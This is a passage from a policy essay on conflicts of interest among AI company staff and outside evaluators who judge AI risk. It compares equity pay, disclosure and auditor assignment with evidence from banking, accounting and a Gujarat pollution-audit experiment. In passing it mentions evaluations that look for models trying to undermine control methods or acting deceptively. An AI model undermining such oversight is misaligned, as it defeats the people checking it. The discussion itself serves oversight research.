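With the match, the employee's own loss halves but the total loss rises to $22 million. Someone who values the charities' money as much as their own would have two and a half times as much at stake as if they had kept everything. They might also find a lenient verdict easier to justify, because they could tell themselves that the money will save lives. Moore and colleagues suggested that people who slant a report for a fee have less need to believe it. A donor may find it harder to dismiss their own motive as greed, and so may be more likely to sincerely believe something mistaken. Nobody appears to have tested this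 on people with donations this large.

Pledging shares to charity weakens an employee's link to the share price only once someone sells the shares. Until the employee's charitable account converts them to cash, recommending that the company halt a release can cost the charity money.

### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Even if every employee judges risk fairly, the company as a whole may not. AI safety researchers have discussed online an argument for this based on limited liability. A company's owners lose their whole investment, but no more, whether the company goes bankrupt or its product destroys the world. A company that followed only its financial interests would therefore accept a risk of catastrophe to avoid a similar risk of bankruptcy, even if none of its employees would make that choice.

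The argument then explains how such a company could overcome its employees' objections without anyone planning it:

- It may hire people who think the danger is small, or who dislike speaking up, perhaps because interviewers consider them a good fit.
- Employees who refuse to do something may lose influence or leave, and the company can replace them. Each employee may then conclude that refusing will achieve nothing, although they could stop the project if enough of them refused together.
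- Managers may divide up information so that few people see the whole danger.

Vale found a firm to certify its dam after two others had refused. An AI company could in principle do the same by replacing each employee who refuses to approve a dangerous release. If one in ten qualified people would approve it, the company would eventually find one of them.

An OpenAI employee who responded to the argument agreed with part of it. The employee wrote that many people who fear extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who care most often leave because they feel stressed or sidelined. It seemed to the employee that people were very rarely fired for acting on such fears. The employee also thought that most staff, as in any company, had no strong views about where their work was leading.

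Many of those who do hold such views stay because they think someone worse would replace them. Benton reports that his former colleagues felt trapped in this way, and Coxon said that Anthropic's staff believed nobody else would act responsibly. The belief may be true for some of them, but if Anthropic's staff think OpenAI would be the more reckless winner of the race, and OpenAI's staff think the same of Anthropic, at least one group is wrong. The belief is also convenient for anyone who would lose millions by leaving, which is a reason to examine it closely but not to reject it.

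Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, told safety-minded employees in October 2026 that they should leave their companies. In his open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he admits that he had fallen into motivated reasoning himself. For years he played down colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing the work he loved. His account suggests that motivated reasoning does not require a financial incentive.

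Bengio accepts that people inside the companies have more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that their safety work is failing to slow the race and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He invites them to join organisations such as LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which he says has commitments of more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments. He therefore gains recruits if he persuades them, though LawZero has no shareholders.

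If worried employees follow his advice, the average estimate of the risk among those who remain will fall even if the models are no safer. The departures might still make the public safer if those who leave become credible critics or independent evaluators. Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems. Whether leaving does more good than staying depends on how much influence the employees had inside the company, which outsiders can seldom observe.

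An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company wants to show that a company can both build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Critics quoted in the article were unconvinced. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Altman has called the race between the companies "a bad thing" and said the situation calls for more caution.

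### Researchers outside the companies

Outside researchers are not paid in AI company shares, but many still need access or money from the companies. An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's permission. Some groups sell evaluations to the companies, and some academics accept grants from them. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman AI. By 2025, METR had said that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it did accept computing credits and free access to their models.

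An evaluator's access resembles the "future business" in Moore and colleagues' experiment, which affected what advisers told their clients but had no visible effect on what the advisers believed. An evaluator who fears losing access might similarly soften a report without changing their mind. Companies have recently begun to let some evaluators work on their premises, which gives them more information but also more access to lose.

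Having several clients may make an evaluator less biased. Members of FDA committees who took money from both a drug's maker and its competitors voted much like members with no financial ties. But competing drug makers want opposite verdicts on a drug, whereas all AI companies would gain if the public thought AI was safe. Working for three rival AI companies might therefore reduce an evaluator's bias about one company's model, but not about whether the whole industry should slow down.

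Donations create a less visible financial tie between AI companies and AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest funders of these groups, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Gifts from Anthropic's staff could soon be much larger. If the founders gave away 1 percent of their pledge in a year, they would give about $1.1 billion. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI held OpenAI equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. A group that hopes for some of it has a reason not to offend the donors, and its budget may depend on a company's share price even though it owns no shares.

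Money can also push outside researchers towards higher estimates of risk. Many donors to AI safety groups give because they think the danger is great, so a group that reported little danger might struggle to raise funds. Anthropic employees who donate to safety work may want alarming research about AI in general but reassuring research about Anthropic. Independence from the AI companies therefore does not guarantee that a group's estimates are impartial.

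### What carries over from other professions

The affiliation effect is the finding most likely to apply to AI companies. It has appeared among students, auditors and forensic experts, often within hours or days. Safety researchers work for years beside the people whose models they assess, and many believe in the company's mission. Paying them in cash instead of shares would not change those relationships or beliefs.

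Bank chiefs' large stakes and power did not help them foresee the financial crisis, and this evidence also seems relevant to AI companies, at least to their founders. But a bank chief in 2006 had little reason to think about the end of the banking system, whereas AI companies' leaders often discuss catastrophe. These leaders are unlikely to overlook the possibility, though they could still misjudge how close it is or overestimate their ability to prevent it.

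Other findings may not apply well to AI companies, because people who assess AI risk get much less feedback than lenders or traders do. They cannot check an estimated 10 percent chance of human extinction against past cases. Lesser failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, are more common and provide feedback on whether safeguards work, but a company can go through many of them without learning how likely extinction is.

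The sums are also far larger than any studied in experiments, and the bias may stop growing once people have all the money they need. A researcher who has already sold $10 million in shares can afford to resign in protest, while a colleague with a mortgage and unvested shares may not be able to. Vested wealth may therefore make some employees more candid, though it also gives them more to lose.

Finally, AI staff would share the worst harm with everyone else, unlike lenders or dam inspectors in a distant office. This should make them more careful, but perhaps not careful enough. The employee with $44 million in shares would lose $8.8 million if a release were halted. If they valued their own life at $100 million, a catastrophe that killed them and wiped out their shares would cost them $144 million. If they thought only of themselves, they would prefer to release the model at any risk of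 catastrophe below about 6 percent, even though the catastrophe might kill billions of others.

Being threatened by a danger also does not always make people see it clearly. Workers who were about to return to the office during the pandemic played down the virus, perhaps because they could do little to change the return date. An AI researcher who can stop a release, or at least believes colleagues would listen, has more use for an accurate estimate of the risk than one who thinks the AI race will go on whatever they say. Coxon described the mood at the companies as "almost resignation", and if he is right, many of their staff think they cannot change the outcome.

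## Which remedies have been tested, and what they suggest for AI

Regulators have tried many ways to keep pay from biasing assessors' judgements of risk, but researchers have properly tested only a few. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, then had other engineers repeat the auditors' measurements.

### Changing who pays

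In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have outside firms audit them, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the research. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements.

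The researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system, which ran for two years:

1. A random draw gave each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
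4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the college engineers visited some of these plants too. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of the plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

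Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so selecting more honest firms doesn't explain the improvement. The experiment mainly shows how to reduce strategic reporting and skipped measurements. It provides much less evidence about sincere bias, since an auditor who makes up a reading knows it is made up.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants'. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28 percent. The drop was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because accurate reports changed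 what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the group got the whole package and there were too few plants to test the parts separately. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor with a fixed fee but no back-checks could keep the fee and skip the work, or take a bribe from the plant. With back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor could still win business by being known as lenient. There is some evidence that pay for accuracy helped on its own, because auditors reported sharply higher pollution when it began. But it began for the whole group at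 once, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the increase.

Gujarat adopted part of the system across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie reports that in 2019 the regulator had not yet introduced back-checks, and its officials were reading through the audit reports instead. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the feasible suggestions. The experiment did not test random assignment without back-checks, so it does not show whether the reduced version works.

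### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure costs little, whereas changing who pays disrupts a whole market. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy against conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The idea is that people who know about an adviser's stake will discount the advice.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make matters worse. In the experiment, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. The estimators earned money for accuracy, but some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. These advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the incentive. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

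Disclosing an adviser's incentive can harm the person it is meant to protect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a jar holds $20. If the incentive is secret, the adviser says $24 and the estimator believes it. If the incentive is disclosed, the adviser says $28 and the estimator takes off $2 to be safe. The estimate is then $26, which is $6 too high instead of $4.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more. Advisers may expect clients to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate, which is strategic reporting. They may also feel that a warning gives them moral permission to exaggerate, much as poker players feel free to bluff because everyone knows the rules. The same researchers developed both explanations through further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

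In the coin experiment, the people receiving advice had little other information and no way to punish a bad adviser. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, changed both conditions. They paired each adviser with an investor, who decided how much money to put into a risky asset. The investment doubled if the investor's estimate of an unknown value was close to the truth, and halved otherwise. The adviser knew more about the value but earned more when the investor's estimate was high, as long as the investor invested something. Only some investors knew how the adviser earned money. Some could also pay to have the adviser fined, although they would not get their own money back.

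Disclosing the incentive alone did not make advisers more biased, but they were still not honest enough. When investors knew about the incentive and could punish bad advice, advisers exaggerated much less and investors' estimates were more accurate. The researchers had predicted that punishment without disclosure would not help, because investors who don't suspect the adviser have no reason to pay to have the adviser fined.

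Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that such results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. An auditor or doctor with a conflict of interest may believe their own advice. Clients then have no obvious lie to punish, and the threat of punishment cannot deter a bias the adviser doesn't notice.

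Disclosure may work better when it goes to experts who have time to check the work and the power to demand changes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that two of its authors co-founded and own equity in Irregular, a company that sells security audits to AI developers. The paper recommends developing audit standards for AI companies, which could bring Irregular more business. RAND, the research organisation that managed the review, gave the reviewers the full disclosure beforehand and asked them to look for recommendations that the authors' interests might have influenced. The paper's readers cannot tell how much difference this made.

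An AI company could likewise publish how many shares its safety researchers own. The public could do little with the figure because outsiders cannot repeat most of the company's tests, but the company's board of directors could use it to decide whose judgement needs a second opinion.

### Pay rules for bankers and accountants

Since 2011, European and British rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis have required banks to reward risk and compliance officers for doing their own jobs well, regardless of how the units they check perform. For example, a risk officer who reviews a trading desk should not get a bigger bonus because the desk had a good year. Under European guidance, most of a risk officer's pay should also be fixed.

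These rules stop pay from depending on the trading desk's results, but it can still depend on the bank's. When senior staff, including heads of risk, receive large bonuses, European law also requires banks to pay at least half in shares or similar instruments and to defer part of the bonus. Regulators wanted staff to care about the bank's long-term health. Cole and colleagues found that penalties for bad loans made Indian loan officers put in more effort, but delaying their bonuses, without making them depend on later losses, removed this extra effort.

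There is little direct evidence on whether separating risk officers' pay makes them better judges of risk. The rules applied to nearly all banks at once and arrived alongside tougher capital requirements, so their effect is hard to isolate. The economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that large American banks whose risk managers had more standing before 2008, measured partly by the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, had fewer bad loans in the crisis. But a cautious bank is also more likely to give its risk managers high standing in the first place. The study covers how much risk officers earn and how much authority they have, but doesn't test whether their pay should depend on the bank's results.

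A bank has many units, so a risk officer who stops one desk from making a trade hardly affects the value of the bank's shares. A safety researcher at Anthropic could have a larger effect, because new models are most of what the company sells. If an AI company copied the bank rule but kept paying safety researchers in its shares, their pay would still depend on the product they check.

American rules for accountants are stricter on this point. They ban an accounting firm, the people who work on an audit or can influence it, and those people's close family members from owning any shares in the company being audited. The ban applies to every audit of a listed company, so researchers have no group of share-owning auditors to compare with the rest, and its effect on audit quality is unknown.

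Enforcing the ban has been difficult. In 2000 an outside investigation required by the SEC found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, and about half the firm's partners admitted to at least one. The ban also still allows companies to pay their auditors. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' study came from a profession that already had this rule, but they still approved a company's accounts more often when they imagined that the company had hired them.

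### Hiding who hired the expert

An expert who doesn't know which side is paying cannot lean towards it. The legal scholar Christopher Robertson has proposed keeping this information from expert witnesses. A lawyer would send the case file to an intermediary, who would choose an expert and pass on the file without naming the client. The lawyer could then decide whether to use the expert's opinion. Because lawyers could still commission several opinions and show the court only the most favourable one, they would also have to reveal how many they had asked for.

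The evidence for blinding is strong but indirect. In Murrie and colleagues' study, forensic experts scored the same offenders differently depending on which side they thought had hired them. In the lawsuit experiments, people who read the case before learning their role were more likely to settle. Robertson and David Yokum tested blinded experts on mock jurors, who found them more persuasive than ordinary paid experts, but the study measured the jurors' trust in the experts and not the experts' accuracy.

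Evaluators who work inside an AI company could do some of their work blind. For example, the company could remove the names from records of its own model and its competitors' models, mix them together and ask graders which records show deception. The graders might recognise a model by its style, but they would find it harder to favour their employer's model. Blinding would not help with the final decision to release a model, because everyone involved knows which company will gain.

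### Cash instead of shares for AI risk evaluators

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Adam Scholl argued that AI companies should pay the people who evaluate risk in cash instead of equity. He wrote that nearly everyone at these companies whose job was to raise the alarm stood to lose a great deal of money by doing so. Scholl thought cash pay would remove this conflict of interest at little cost compared with more ambitious safety measures.

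People who replied to Scholl raised several problems with paying risk evaluators in cash. One respondent argued that a warning is more convincing when it costs the speaker money. A researcher who recommends halting a model and loses $2 million as a result is plainly not doing it for attention. The same respondent thought that evaluators should be ordinary employees, because colleagues are more likely to accept bad news from someone they see as one of their own. If evaluators were the only ones paid in cash, the rest of the company might treat them as outsiders. The respondent still concluded that AI companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

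A hypothetical example shows what a company gains and loses when warning costs evaluators money. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and evaluators paid in cash flag 90 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones. Evaluators paid in shares are more reluctant to warn, and flag 60 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones.

| | Paid in cash | Paid in shares |
|---|---|---|
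| Chance that a model is dangerous if the evaluator warns | 33 percent | 57 percent |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if the evaluator doesn't warn | 1.4 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Dangerous models that get no warning | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |

Warnings from evaluators who hold shares are more credible than warnings from those paid in cash, but the shareholders' silence is about three times as dangerous. Silence matters more than warnings because companies release models when evaluators do not object. The numbers are invented, and the comparison could favour shares if colleagues ignored warnings from evaluators paid in cash.

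Another reply to Scholl's critics was that a company's response to a risk estimate should not depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much they stand to lose by giving it. The company could instead decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk. The person who raised the objection agreed in principle but did not expect AI companies to be run that well, and noted that it is hard to specify the right actions beforehand. OpenAI had such a policy, but it was unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face had crossed the threshold.

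Cost was also a concern. One commenter estimated that mid-level engineers at the leading companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing a thousand people's equity with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. At OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in shares per employee, switching 100 evaluators to cash would cost $150 million a year, though the company would keep the shares it would otherwise have given them.

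Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Safety researchers run the tests, but executives decide what to do about the results, and an engineer may be the first to notice that something is wrong. One person wanted all technical and policy staff to give up profit-making equity, which would cost far more. A narrow definition would make it harder for people to move between safety and other work, because each move would change how they were paid.

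Commenters also suggested replacing equity with better-targeted incentives. One idea was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Another was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then give them a large prize. Someone pointed out that this would exclude evaluators without other income, and that people who work unpaid often receive money or other benefits from another source. A prize also cannot reward someone who correctly predicts human extinction.

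Employees would keep the shares they already own even if companies paid future salaries in cash. Someone with $10 million in Anthropic shares would still have the same stake unless they could sell it. An effective rule would therefore have to cover existing holdings, as the accountants' rule does.

Cash pay would also not remove the affiliation effect, since the advisers in Moore and colleagues' study leaned towards their clients even when paid a flat fee. An evaluator on a cash salary still has a manager, friends at the company and a job to lose. Cash pay would probably do more to make evaluators willing to report dangers they already see than to correct the judgement of those who have come to see the danger as the company does.

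### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators may avoid some of these ties, but they need information that only the company has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies have usually negotiated access through private contracts and had considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compared the plan to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members, company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants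 s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

Anthropic also says that outside evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate. American regulators expect the same of accountants. Anthropic's own safety researchers, however, receive shares in the company.

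*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and shows how the redactions work in practice. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

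Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. The November team had closer access to one company, but readers could check less of its reasoning. The redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's interpretation, though Anthropic may have a good reason for them, since publishing the details could speed up the race between companies. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Kunda's work suggests that people's wishes influence their judgement most in that situation.

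Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks that METR is too close to Anthropic to be trusted in this way. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that some of these ties are close enough to disqualify an accountant from an audit. He also points out that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The worry about closeness is reasonable given the affiliation effect, though the few people who understand these models well enough to evaluate them tend to know one another.

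If METR still refuses payment from AI companies for its evaluations, its income depends less on Anthropic's approval than Gujarat auditors' income depended on the approval of the plants that paid them. But Anthropic chose METR and can decide whether to invite it back. The Gujarat experiment took that choice away from plants by assigning auditors at random.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR and three other groups. Apollo Research and Transluce test how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies their inner workings. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

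Each group has a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

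Many AI safety researchers thought this fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work, but agreed that they lacked an employee's access. Short projects also make the hope of renewal more important, because an assessor with six weeks on site has to think about the next invitation almost immediately.

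Brundage and colleagues say that groups like these are generally funded by a mix of charitable donations and payments from AI companies. Assessors can also have stakes other than payment for an assessment. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so one of Goodfire's shareholders competes with the company Goodfire is assessing. An assessor might also hope for a well-paid job at OpenAI. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which generally make people wait before moving between a company and its assessor.

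| | Who picks the assessor | What the assessed company can do about the report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gujarat audits | The plant | Hire a more lenient auditor | Usually little, because the regulator distrusts the reports |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | Dispute it, but not replace the auditor | Severe penalties for many of the worst polluters |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Require redactions, but not veto conclusions | METR can publish a warning, and Anthropic decides what to do |
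| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Redact confidential information and ask for delays | Assessors can publish a warning, and OpenAI decides what to do |

Back-checks would be harder to apply to AI than random assignment. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, or check whether the company's monitoring covers everything it should. But that team would need the same access as the first, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. No team can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe the way an engineer measures smoke. If AI companies paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team about that chance, two teams that overlooked the same problem would both earn the bonus.

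### The auditors due by the end of 2026

According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its November pilots as a way of meeting it. The companies may therefore be able to count work they have already arranged towards the pledge.

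If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system more than the experiment. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls appear at the end of January 2027. Until then, auditors will have few common standards to check companies against. TÜV SÜD's engineers certified the Brumadinho dam after lowering the pass mark, and a company could more easily find an auditor with a low pass mark if there were no official one.

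Governments or the industry could change who pays for audits. Brundage and colleagues list several options, including a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the whole industry, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in sensitive work. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence about which works best. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could get more work if companies needed more audits.

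Money should not be the main obstacle. The same paper estimates that only a few hundred people specialise in this kind of safety evaluation. Paying 300 of them $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, one-fortieth of the roughly $6 billion in shares that OpenAI gave its staff in 2025. Insurers pay for ordinary losses, such as those from a cyberattack, so they have good reason to want accurate estimates of them. They have less reason to study a catastrophe that would bankrupt them or leave nobody to make a claim.

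Random assignment would be awkward because there are so few evaluators, and some specialise in biology or deception. A regulator could still choose at random from a short list of groups qualified in each subject. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an assignment could last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI companies, whose systems take a long time to understand, but would also give the affiliation effect more time to develop.

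Gujarat's old audit system had safeguards too. The High Court's scheme required auditors to renew their certification every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any firm that filed false reports. More than a decade later, plants still chose and paid their auditors, and 29 percent of the readings the researchers checked falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.
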